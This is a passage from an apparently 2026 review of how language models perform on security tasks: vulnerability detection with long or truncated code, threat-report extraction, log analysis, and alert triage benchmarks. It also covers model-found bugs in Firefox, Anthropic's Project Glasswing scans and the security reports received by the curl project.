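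As a remedy, Du and colleagues suggest having the model first recite the relevant evidence, then answer from a new, short prompt that contains the recited text and the question. This improved GPT-4o's results on RULER, a set of long-input tests, by up to 4 per cent.

### Functions longer than the limit

Truncation was common in early research on vulnerability detection. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers from leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. In 24 of them, at least some inputs were, or probably were, too long for the model. Of the 15 papers on vulnerability detection, eight used at least one model that could read no more than 512 tokens.

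The researchers then measured the vulnerable functions in three widely used datasets.

| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | Over 512 tokens | Over 1,024 tokens | Over 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 12,460 | 41.7% | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 51.8% | 30.8% | 14.5% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 64.9% | 43.2% | 22.6% |

Truncation can remove the flaw a model is meant to detect, as in one function from the PostgreSQL database program. Line 73, which starts at token 692, multiplies the number of entries by the size of each one. On 32-bit systems the result can be too large for the computer to store, which lets the program write outside its allotted memory. A model limited to 512 tokens never receives that line, but if it answers "vulnerable", the benchmark still counts a correct detection.

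The flaw in a long function may come before the cut-off, so the percentages don't measure how many flaws are missed. They also leave out cases where the whole function fits but the code needed to judge it is elsewhere in the program, so Evertz and colleagues call them a lower bound on the problem.

A single function easily fits in a million-token window, but teams that run smaller models on their own computers can still reach the limit. Basic and Giaretta (2026), in *Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs*, ran a compressed version of Mistral Small 3.2 with a 4,096-token window for both the prompt and the answer. The longer Java samples fitted as source code, but many were too long as syntax trees, which list every element of a program and how the elements nest. A more compact format that describes the program's conditions and actions fitted and gave better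 overall results on these samples than the source code. The samples were synthetic, so the gain may not carry over to real projects.

### The position of a flaw in a file

A model can miss a flaw even when the whole file fits in its context window. *If LLMs Would Just Look* (2024) describes a file in which a model found the flawed line in two of ten attempts, and reports that accuracy fell as the number of lines increased. The longer programs may also have been harder to analyze, which could explain part of that decline.

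Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, dealt with this problem by moving the same vulnerable lines to different places in files of different sizes. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and two Mixtral models on three common flaws in web software. The models tended to miss flaws near the end of larger files, whereas earlier research on long texts had mostly found that models overlook material in the middle. A team therefore can't assume that models will reliably notice material in any one part of the input for every task.

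Sovrano and colleagues also split the files into smaller pieces and looked for the best size for each model and type of flaw. This increased recall by more than 37 per cent on average. However, a model that checks a file in ten pieces has ten chances to raise a false alarm. Splitting can also separate two pieces of code that are dangerous only in combination.

### Adding related functions

A reviewer can recognise some flaws only by seeing more than one function. For example, one function in libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, could report success while returning an empty pointer (a reference to no data). This is harmless if the calling function checks for an empty pointer, but one calling function used the pointer without checking.

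*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (Lira, Fonseca and colleagues, April 2026) tested four inexpensive models on 509 vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Python. The models saw each vulnerable function alone, with the functions it calls, or with the functions that call it, to test whether the added code helped. The table shows the share of vulnerable functions that each model flagged. Each cell compares the same functions without and with the added code, and an asterisk marks a change that is significant after correction for the number of tests.

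| Model | Alone → with called functions | Alone → with calling functions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.2% → 97.9% | 96.8% → 97.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 95.5% | 99.3% → 96.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.6% → 84.2% | 87.8% → 77.0%* |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73.8% → 54.0%* | 70.6% → 69.2% |

The extra code never raised detection significantly. Most of the evidence comes from C, where GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 75.6 per cent of functions shown alone, 51.0 per cent shown with the functions they call, and 68.8 per cent shown with the functions that call them. These figures somewhat overstate the effect because the researchers could not find related functions for every case, so the three groups differ. In Python, at most 27 functions per model had added code, and none of the changes was significant. The C++ sample was too small to support any conclusion.

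In C, adding called functions increased the average prompt from 2,367 to 4,785 tokens, and adding calling functions increased it to 4,586. Yet GPT-4.1 Mini lost 20 points with called functions and only 1 with calling functions, so the content of the added code must have mattered, not just its length. Lira and colleagues suggest that irrelevant code distracts the GPT models, while Claude and Gemini use only the relevant parts, but they did not test this. The prompt may also have contributed, since the published template puts the related code directly after the target function without labeling either.

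Every function in the study was vulnerable, so Lira and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives. The study therefore also can't show whether the extra code made the models' judgement worse or only changed how readily they flagged code as vulnerable.

According to *Towards Secure Logging* (2026), adding a concise description of the specific issue helped models detect security problems in logging code, the part of a program that records events. Complex or redundant context often hampered detection. The models had particular trouble noticing when a program failed to mask sensitive data before recording it.

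### Retrieving code on demand

A human reviewer usually begins with a suspicion and looks up only the code needed to test it. *DREA* (Sun and Meng, 2026) describes a system that works this way. One model, the planner, generates a hypothesis about a possible flaw and requests particular facts, such as where the program checks a user's permissions. A smaller model, the explorer, searches the project and returns a structured summary. The planner then revises its hypothesis and either requests more facts or gives a verdict.

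In one case, a web application's function for publishing drafts appeared safe because it checked whether the user had permission to publish, but it did not check whether that permission covered the particular draft. The flaw became clear when the system found both that similar functions checked the individual draft and that the default policy allowed anyone to publish.

Sun and Meng tested three planners on 100 Python functions, each in a vulnerable and a fixed version. They counted a pair as correct only if the model flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the fixed one. A model with no skill would get about as many pairs backwards as right.

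| Planner | Function alone: correct pairs | Function alone: reversed pairs | DREA: correct pairs | DREA: reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 12 | 42 | 7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 26 | 15 | 34 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 4 | 30 | 5 |

DREA increased the number of correct pairs for all three planners, but the best result still had 58 of 100 pairs wrong. To find out why DREA helped, Sun and Meng compared four ways of giving code to DeepSeek. In the single-agent version, DeepSeek searched the project itself and received the raw code. The last column gives the distance between vulnerable and fixed functions, calculated from the published rates as in the first section.

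| Input | Tokens per case through the planning model | Recall | False positive rate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function alone | 3,000 | 39% | 32% | 0.19 |
| Whole file | 20,000 | 57% | 41% | 0.40 |
| Single agent | 442,000 | 73% | 64% | 0.25 |
| DREA | 88,000 | 80% | 45% | 0.97 |

The single agent processed five times as many tokens as DREA's planner but was much worse at separating the two groups. Sun and Meng attribute the difference to DREA's summaries, which keep most of the raw code out of the planner's input. That is plausible, but DREA also used a second model for the searches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of summarising. The test also covered only one planner.

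With DeepSeek as planner, DREA used 37 per cent more tokens on the vulnerable functions it missed than on those it detected, so more searching did not mean a better answer. Sun and Meng think long searches are mostly a sign of a hard case.

The models often flagged vulnerable code for the wrong reason. Sun and Meng had GPT-4.1 compare each explanation with the official description of the flaw and the developers' fix. Across the three models, with and without DREA, between 26 and 55 per cent of correct detections had flawed explanations. With DREA, DeepSeek flagged 80 of the 100 vulnerable functions but explained only 36 of them correctly, compared with 23 when it was given the function alone. The usual mistake was to blame poor checking of user input, whatever the actual flaw.

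An explanation counted as wrong if it described a different flaw, even a plausible one. Despite this strict standard, two security researchers agreed with GPT-4.1 in 96 and 94 per cent of 50 sampled cases. A developer who receives a correct verdict with the wrong explanation may change the code without fixing the flaw.

Lira and colleagues found much better explanations. Their single human rater gave Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations full marks in 93.6 per cent of cases when the model was given only the function. The two studies used different flaws, models and raters, so it's unclear which figure is closer to what a team should expect.

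### Threat reports at full length

Early tests of fact extraction from threat reports mostly used very short texts. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) lists tests whose inputs averaged 18 to 106 words. Its own test used 350 complete reports, which averaged 3,009 words and ran up to 21,569. Even the longest report fit within the context windows of the three models tested (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2), so truncation does not explain their errors.

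The models had to extract four kinds of facts, and the researchers compared the results with a manually checked dataset. A campaign counted as correct only if the model got both the attacking group and the starting date right. An attack vector is the method of entry, such as an email with a malicious link. The table shows precision and recall when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Fact | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large 2 |
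|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 72% / 72% | 77% / 77% | 74% / 74% |
| Attacking group | 87% / 87% | 89% / 89% | 89% / 89% |
| Exploited vulnerabilities | 67% / 87% | 69% / 90% | 72% / 90% |
| Attack vector | 53% / 75% | 68% / 74% | 67% / 83% |

The models found about nine in ten of the exploited vulnerabilities, but about three in ten of the vulnerabilities they listed were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues point out that a report on one attack often mentions other groups and the methods they used elsewhere. A model can copy such a detail accurately but attribute it to the wrong attack.

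Adding worked examples to the prompt improved all three models' extraction of vulnerabilities but worsened the extraction of group names. Further training on some of the reports also had mixed results. It raised Gemini's combined precision and recall score for attack vectors from 0.71 to 0.87 but lowered its recall of vulnerabilities from 90 to 63 per cent. The published scores for GPT-4o and Mistral after training are identical for all four kinds of facts, which suggests a copying error.

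To measure consistency, Mezzi and colleagues ran each prompt ten times at temperature zero. Average precision and recall in fact extraction were fairly stable, with intervals at most 2 points wide, although the researchers call the models inconsistent. The intervals do not show how often the answers for individual reports changed. Results varied more, by up to 6 points, when the models had to supply facts about a group from memory.

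Calibration describes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 are correct. Mezzi and colleagues could test this only for GPT-4o, using the probabilities of the tokens in its answers. Without examples or further training, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 13 points for attack vectors to 28 for vulnerabilities. Further training widened the gap for campaigns from 25 to 48 points. The researchers conclude that the model was overconfident, but this measure doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. Either way, a team could not safely rely on high confidence to accept answers automatically.

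The study does not show that length caused the errors. In one example, a model extracted every fact correctly from a paragraph but added wrong groups and dates when given the full report. Mezzi and colleagues did not repeat this comparison systematically, and the earlier tests on short texts used other models and data. A controlled test would run the same model on the relevant paragraphs with and without the rest of each report.

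All three models are now old. *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, October 2026) states that modern models can process full reports in one pass, but with "noticeable performance degradation". The task was to match reports to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. In Jin and Shin's system, several models propose techniques, and a separate procedure weighs the evidence for and against each one. The system was more precise than frontier models including GPT-5.5, and its precision fell by about half as much as theirs when conflicting statements or material from other reports were added. Misleading material therefore still affects newer models, but Mezzi and colleagues tested a different task, so the results can't show how much models have improved since then.

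### Logs

Logs can exceed even a large context window, so developers usually reduce them before giving them to a model. *LLMLogAnalyzer* (2025) describes a tool that groups similar entries. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses targeted queries to select relevant records. Across 17 malware scenarios, the system's average recall was 94 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 89 per cent with DeepSeek V3 and 81 per cent with Llama 3.1 70B. These figures measure the queries and the model together. If a query leaves out the decisive record, the model does not receive it, just as if the log had been cut off, and a better model cannot recover it.

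A tool may also process only part of its input. Bartell (2026), in *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, gave 2,000 emails to ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, six times each. ChatGPT accepted the full set but scored it inconsistently. Copilot was accurate on the messages it processed but did not process them all, and Gemini returned some partial or malformed results. An accuracy figure covers only the messages a tool processed, so a team should also check that every item it submitted has a verdict.

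As of October 2026, there appears to be no published controlled test of how input length affects a model's reading of security logs, although one of the newer benchmarks for investigating attacks may include one. Such a test would keep the records of one attack the same while varying their position in the log and the number of harmless records around them. The padding experiments are a poor substitute because the essays and spaces used as padding look nothing like the evidence. In a real log, thousands of harmless logins may differ from the attacker's only in an address or a time.

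## Alert triage: replayed attacks and the arithmetic of volume

An alert rarely contains all the evidence needed to judge it. It may report one failed request to a web server, while the signs of an attack lie in hundreds of other records from the same minute. A model that triages alerts therefore has to decide what to search for and when to stop, and its verdict depends on what those searches return.

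In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested this process in October 2026 by replaying a recorded attack on a simulated company network. They fed four days of logs, in time order, into Wazuh, an open-source system that collects logs, applies detection rules and raises alerts. Their sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 from ordinary activity such as staff logging in to email.

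Each investigation began with a single alert. The model could look up related alerts, search for a user name or address, count alerts over a period and look for unusual patterns. It then had to dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst. The main tests used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, which is well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

### One model, five ways of investigating

The researchers compared five common ways of organising the model's work. In Direct-Prompt, the model makes up to three searches and then decides. In ReAct, it makes up to five, using each result to choose the next search. Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict. In Self-Refine, the model investigates, criticises its decision and may change it. In Chain-of-Verification, it writes and answers questions to check its decision before confirming or changing it. Some of the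 counts below are calculated from the published scores.

| Approach | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Share missed | False alarms (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 40.4% | 1 |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 51.1% | 65 |
| ReAct | 116 | 51.6% | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 54.2% | 3 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 | 70.2% | 69 |

The simplest approach did best. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens per alert as Direct-Prompt and missed 67 more attack alerts.

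All 225 alerts belong to one campaign, so an analyst would very probably have noticed the attack from the 134 alerts that Direct-Prompt escalated, even though it missed the rest. A high miss rate matters more for attack steps that raise only one or two alerts, and the sample contains few of those. A tool guessing the addresses of hidden web pages produced 126 of the alerts, and a scan of the WordPress publishing software produced 94. Only three come from a scan for other services, and two from the attacker gaining administrator rights.

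The approaches often missed different alerts. Of the 225, 199 were escalated by at least one approach, so a team that escalated everything any of the five flagged would reach 88 per cent recall, but with 143 false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues infer that much of the loss depends on how the investigation is organised. Random variation may also explain some of it. Each approach handled each alert only once, so the data don't show how often two runs of the same approach would disagree.

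### Empty searches, self-review and easy dismissals

Three failures recur in the transcripts. The first is that models dismissed attack alerts after their searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one did. Four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88 per cent of attack alerts after finding nothing.

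An empty result shows only that one search had no matches, and the model may have searched for the wrong address or too short a period. Across the five approaches, the model dismissed the alert in 1,148 investigations without finding any records. In 211 of these, or 18.4 per cent, the alert came from the attack. Attack alerts make up 18.0 per cent of the whole sample, so finding nothing was no evidence that an alert was safe.

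However, the models may have been dismissing any alert they found no reason to escalate, rather than treating an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. They dismissed most harmless alerts whether or not they found records. Either way, none of the five approaches checked whether it had searched widely enough. Empty searches explain only part of the problem, because the model had found at least one record in 391 of the 602 misses.

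The second failure was self-review, which made more decisions wrong than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, which raised its false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification cut the number of attack alerts escalated from 121 to 67. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had found no new record, so it was reinterpreting the same evidence. The models abandoned their own correct verdicts here, whereas models that judge code can defer too readily to an earlier verdict.

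The third failure was that the models investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. A dismissal should require more evidence, because an analyst can correct a mistaken escalation but a dismissed alert may never get another look. The models ran roughly the same number of searches before either decision, and in four of the five approaches, fewer searches found anything before a dismissal than before an escalation. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before dismissing and 1.24 before escalating. Some of this gap may come from the data, since a scan leaves many related records and an ordinary event may leave few.

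### Separating the investigator from the judge

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA to address these failures. The system gives the same model three separate roles and works in rounds.

1. The Strategist plans the investigation and requests up to five searches per round.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software without a language model, runs each search. It writes the result to a shared ledger that no role can overwrite, and distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
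3. The Strategist proposes a verdict and cites its evidence. If it has used up its searches, it must decide on what it has.
4. The Adversary sees the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for unsupported claims, contradictions and missing evidence.
5. The Judge weighs both sides, then decides or orders another round, up to a limit of three. Escalation requires concrete evidence of an attack. Dismissal requires either a positive harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete search.

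In one case, someone had logged in to the same mailbox seven times in three minutes. The Strategist called this an attack with 95 per cent confidence, because the pace suggested a script. The Adversary objected that no login had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1 per cent) and raised 12 false alarms. It escalated 18.4 per cent of all alerts, slightly more than the share that came from the attack. It averaged 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

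The Strategist was responsible for all of the gain in detection. The Judge changed 31 proposed verdicts in this test, each time stopping a false alarm, and never ordered a second round. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts and 246 harmless ones, the Strategist alone caught 50 attack alerts, the same number as the full system. It raised five false alarms, compared with the full system's one, but used less than a fifth of the tokens.

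The Strategist's instructions may explain much of its success. They state that missing an attack is far worse than raising a false alarm, which is a legitimate change of goal. They also warn that a search with no results doesn't show that an alert is harmless, and that the alert's text may be the only sign of a scan. Nearly all the attack alerts in the sample come from scans, and the researchers adjusted the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording. When they removed roles to test each one's contribution, they kept the Strategist and its instructions. The results therefore don't show how much Direct-Prompt would have improved with a few sentences added to its prompt.

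The choice of model also mattered. With the full system on the smaller test, the F1 score was 0.95 for Qwen3.5 9B, 0.72 for GPT-OSS 120B and 0.10 for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3.5 9B scored highest, though it is far smaller than GPT-OSS 120B.

### Two rules that find nearly every attack alert

The benchmark is easier than these results suggest. Tsegai and colleagues list the detection rules behind the 1,247 alerts.

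| Detection rule | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server error (code 400) | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated web server errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Successful email login | 0 | 433 |
| General intrusion-detection event | 0 | 275 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

The two web server rules cover 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those rules and dismissed the rest would have 97.8 per cent recall and no false alarms. Both results are better than AIDA's, and the program would not need a language model or any searches.

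That program is unsuitable for deployment because choosing its two rules requires knowing the answers, and on a busy public website, faulty software and harmless automated visitors can trigger the same errors. It would also miss both alerts about the attacker gaining administrator rights, one of which AIDA caught. Such an alert may matter more than a hundred from a scan. Still, a high score on this sample is weak evidence that a system investigates well, because a system can get one by recognising a single kind of alert.

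In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) independently found the same weakness. They ranked 23,116 published Wazuh alerts from the same recording without a language model. They scored each ranking by the chance that a randomly chosen attack alert ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ranking by the severity level of each detection rule scored 0.99, and ranking by the number of nearby alerts on the same machine scored 1.00.

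Severity worked much less well elsewhere. It averaged 0.72 across eight sets of alerts from five environments, and was close to guessing on three of the sets. Uetz and colleagues combined severity with other simple signals, such as how many different rules fire on one machine within an hour. This combination averaged 0.92 when they tested it on each set with settings tuned on the other seven. They suggest it as a baseline for language-model triage, and a team could reasonably ask any vendor to beat it.

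AIDA also did well on a second recording with 20 attack alerts and 317 harmless ones, missing one attack and raising two false alarms. To investigate the missed alert, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, so it found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge received the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the Strategist.

The second recording repeats the attack in the first, though. According to *A Modular Framework for Rapidly Building Intrusion Predictors* (2025), all eight recordings in this collection contain the same sequence of nine attack stages, with different background traffic and scan intensity. The test shows that AIDA handles a different mix of alerts, but gives little evidence about other kinds of attack.

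### What a structured workflow added

In June 2026, Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* described an even larger improvement. Four models flagged none of the attack cases when given an alert and a log summary, but flagged 93 per cent on average inside a structured workflow. The article attributed the difference "almost entirely to the structure".

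*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) is the study behind the article. It used half an hour of logs from a web server under attack and half an hour from the same server when it was not under attack. Each investigation started with an invented alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour". In the simple version, the model received this alert and an overview of the network sensor's records, with counts of events and the most frequent warnings and addresses.

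In the first call, the model chose up to four prepared database queries and a keyword search of the server's text logs, and it could also write one query itself. Software ran these searches. The model summarised the results in a second call, and in a third it gave a verdict or requested one more round. The table shows the verdicts from 100 runs of each model in each condition, in the order malicious / benign / uncertain.

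| Model | Attack, overview only | Attack, workflow | No attack, workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

The paper's text states that every model called the attack benign when given only the overview. The published figures contradict this, because 264 of the 400 verdicts were "uncertain". A team that sends uncertain cases to an analyst would have caught the attack in about two-thirds of cases.

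The workflow helped mainly by supplying evidence. Help Net Security writes that the models had the same data in both versions, but the overview came only from the network sensor. The keyword search retrieved the login records, which showed 286 failed logins for one user from one address. Without that fact, "uncertain" was a sensible answer. The instructions also helped, because they required the keyword search and listed repeated login failures among the behaviours to look for. To measure the effect of the three separate calls, a study would have to give the same records to a single call.

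The 93 per cent figure also comes from only one attack. The 100 runs show how consistently a model judges one half-hour of logs. Eilertsen and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. GPT-5-mini flagged the attack every time but never cleared the harmless period, so on these logs it would have saved an analyst no work.

Newer models may search more persistently. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models files and tools and had them answer 229 questions about 25 security incidents. GPT-4o gave up on 25.8 per cent of the questions and GPT-5 on 0.4 per cent. GPT-5 still answered 14.9 per cent incorrectly. It answered every question correctly for just five incidents, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for eight.

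*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides triage among several specialised agents. It reports an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts needing action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent that could use tools. Median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds. Unlike the other two studies, this one used investigations from real security teams.

CORTEX's evaluation does not support a comparison with AIDA. Wei and colleagues report neither the number of test alerts nor the recall, and they calculate what they call the false positive rate from the alerts the system dismissed. The instructions for CORTEX's agents, which run on GPT-5-mini, contain fixed rules for escalation. For one kind of file-access alert, the agent must escalate if an existing risk score is above 1,000, which a line of ordinary code could do. Wei and colleagues don't say whether the single agent received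 the same rules, so CORTEX's improvement over it may come from the rules rather than from dividing the work among agents.

### Ten attacks in 10,000 alerts

Attack alerts make up 18 per cent of the main sample in the AIDA study, but they are far rarer in practice. Tsegai and colleagues write that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day and that only a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. They cite *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a study of a real operations centre by Yang, Chen and colleagues. At such volumes, the false positive rate largely determines what reaches the analysts.

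AIDA raised 12 false alarms on 1,022 harmless alerts, a false positive rate of 1.17 per cent. Suppose a team receives 10,000 alerts, 10 of them from real attacks, and the benchmark rates still apply.

- True escalations: 10 × 0.969 = 9.7
- False escalations: 9,990 × 0.0117 = 117
- Precision: 9.7 / (9.7 + 117) = 8 per cent

In the benchmark, 95 per cent of AIDA's escalations were genuine attacks. The system distinguishes attacks from harmless activity equally well in both cases, and only the mix of alerts differs. The table applies the same calculation to other versions.

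| System | Precision in the benchmark | True escalations per 10,000 | False escalations per 10,000 | Precision per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 99% | 6 | 10 | 38% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 49% | 3 | 674 | 0.4% |
| AIDA, Strategist's proposals | 84% | 9.7 | 420 | 2% |
| AIDA, final verdicts | 95% | 9.7 | 117 | 8% |

The Judge is much more valuable when attacks are rare. It removed 31 false alarms in the benchmark, which looks like a modest improvement, but it removes about 300 in the example and leaves analysts with less than a third of the work. A team comparing the two versions by benchmark score could easily decide that the extra calls were not worth the cost.

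Direct-Prompt now has the higher precision, but it misses four of the ten attack alerts. It also raised only one false alarm, too few to estimate its false positive rate well, and the true rate could plausibly be several times higher. AIDA's 12 false alarms are still a small count. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its false positive rate is about 0.7 to 2.0 per cent, or 67 to 204 false escalations in the example.

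A precision of 8 per cent can still be useful. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, AIDA's 127 escalations take 21 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000 alerts. AIDA would need a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, less than a tenth of its measured rate, for half of its escalations to be genuine.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the rates would carry over to a large company. The second recording gives some support, with two false alarms among 317 harmless alerts (0.6 per cent), but it comes from the same collection. More than 95 per cent of the harmless alerts in the main sample came from three detection rules, and a large company has many more kinds of unusual but legitimate activity. Real attackers may also avoid the noisy scans that account for nearly all the attack alerts. A team can measure its own false positive rate within days by counting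 the escalations that analysts reject, but it learns about missed attacks only if it also checks a sample of the dismissed alerts.

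## Reports from tools in daily use

The best evidence that language models already do useful security work comes from software projects whose developers can check a finding by running the program. A program that crashes on an input has a bug, however the tester worded the prompt. In 2026, models found hundreds of flaws in code that specialists had been examining for decades.

### Hundreds of flaws in Firefox

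In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops and sells Claude, spent two weeks searching the Firefox browser for errors with Claude Opus 4.6. After twenty minutes, the model reported a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has released. An attacker may be able to fill that memory with harmful data. Three Anthropic researchers reproduced the error before reporting it to Firefox's developer, Mozilla. By then the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser, and Mozilla asked Anthropic to send all the findings in bulk without checking each one.

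The search covered nearly 6,000 files and led to 112 reports. Mozilla classed 22 of the findings as vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes the other 90 as ordinary bugs. Mozilla's engineers could verify the reports quickly because each included a minimal test case. Some of the less serious findings overlapped with what fuzzing had found, which is a method that feeds a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs, but the model also found types of logic errors that fuzzing had missed.

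Mozilla then built its own search system and tried a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits that model with finding 271 of the security bugs fixed in Firefox 150. Of these, 180 were high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. One of the published examples had been in the browser for 15 years and another for 20.

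The system gives each job one target file. Mozilla says the core instruction tells the model that this part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. The model runs its test cases and drops suspicions it can't reproduce, so this leading prompt may waste computing time but should cause few false alarms. If a model could only answer "safe" or "vulnerable", the same prompt might make it flag more safe code as well as more vulnerable code, as alarming wording did in the code-review experiments.

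Mozilla's earlier attempts, in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read code without running it, produced too many false positives to be practical. Mozilla credits the later improvement to better models and better ways of using them. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 as Opus 4.6 did in Firefox 148, but the search system also changed between the two, so the increase can't be credited to the model alone.

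People still did much of the work, with more than 100 contributing code to the fixes and others sorting the reports, testing the patches and managing the releases. Mozilla rates a bug as high-severity from its symptoms, such as a memory error, and generally doesn't build an attack to check whether the bug can be exploited, so the rating doesn't prove that it can be. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to exploit the bugs it had found, several hundred attempts produced working attacks for only two of them, in a test environment without some of the browser's normal protections.

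### Thousands of findings, few known patches

Anthropic has also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), the model reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 90.6 per cent of those to be valid and 62.4 per cent to be high or critical.

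Anthropic applies the second rate to all 6,202 findings and expects nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities. That projection holds only if the assessed findings resemble the rest. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a true positive, or "valid" finding, as one that a reviewing firm confirmed as real, including duplicates and problems that nobody intends to fix. A high rate therefore shows that the model rarely reports nonexistent problems, but not that the problems it finds are new or worth fixing.

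By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) found it suspicious that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures without details. Anthropic said the count was low because the usual 90-day disclosure period had only begun, some projects patch flaws without announcing them, and maintainers were overloaded.

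On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 5,087 disclosed vulnerabilities in 680 projects and knew of patches for 629 of the vulnerabilities, or 12 per cent. Many of the disclosures may be recent, and a missing patch doesn't make a finding false. But most of the findings don't yet have a known fix from a maintainer to support the judgement of Anthropic and the firms it works with.

### What the curl project received

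The maintainers of curl, a program and code library for transferring data, have described in unusual detail what it is like to receive security reports. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, sells support for curl but not language models, and has criticised both bad machine-written reports and the publicity around Mythos. In *The pressure*, published in May 2026, he wrote that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he spent almost all his working days on them.

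The quality of the reports fell sharply in 2025 and then recovered. In one December week, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, counted twelve submissions through the reporting platform HackerOne, none of which was a confirmed vulnerability. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reported that the invented flaws largely disappeared from March, although almost every report now showed signs of AI use.

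| Period | Volume of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Less than half the 2025 rate | Above 15% |
| 2025 | – | Below 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The workload of curl's maintainers did not fall as the reports improved. Of every 100 reports in 2025, fewer than 5 described a real vulnerability. At the spring 2026 rate, curl would have received about 200 reports in the same length of time, of which about 30 described real vulnerabilities. The maintainers also had to investigate the other 170, and around half of those described ordinary bugs that needed fixing.

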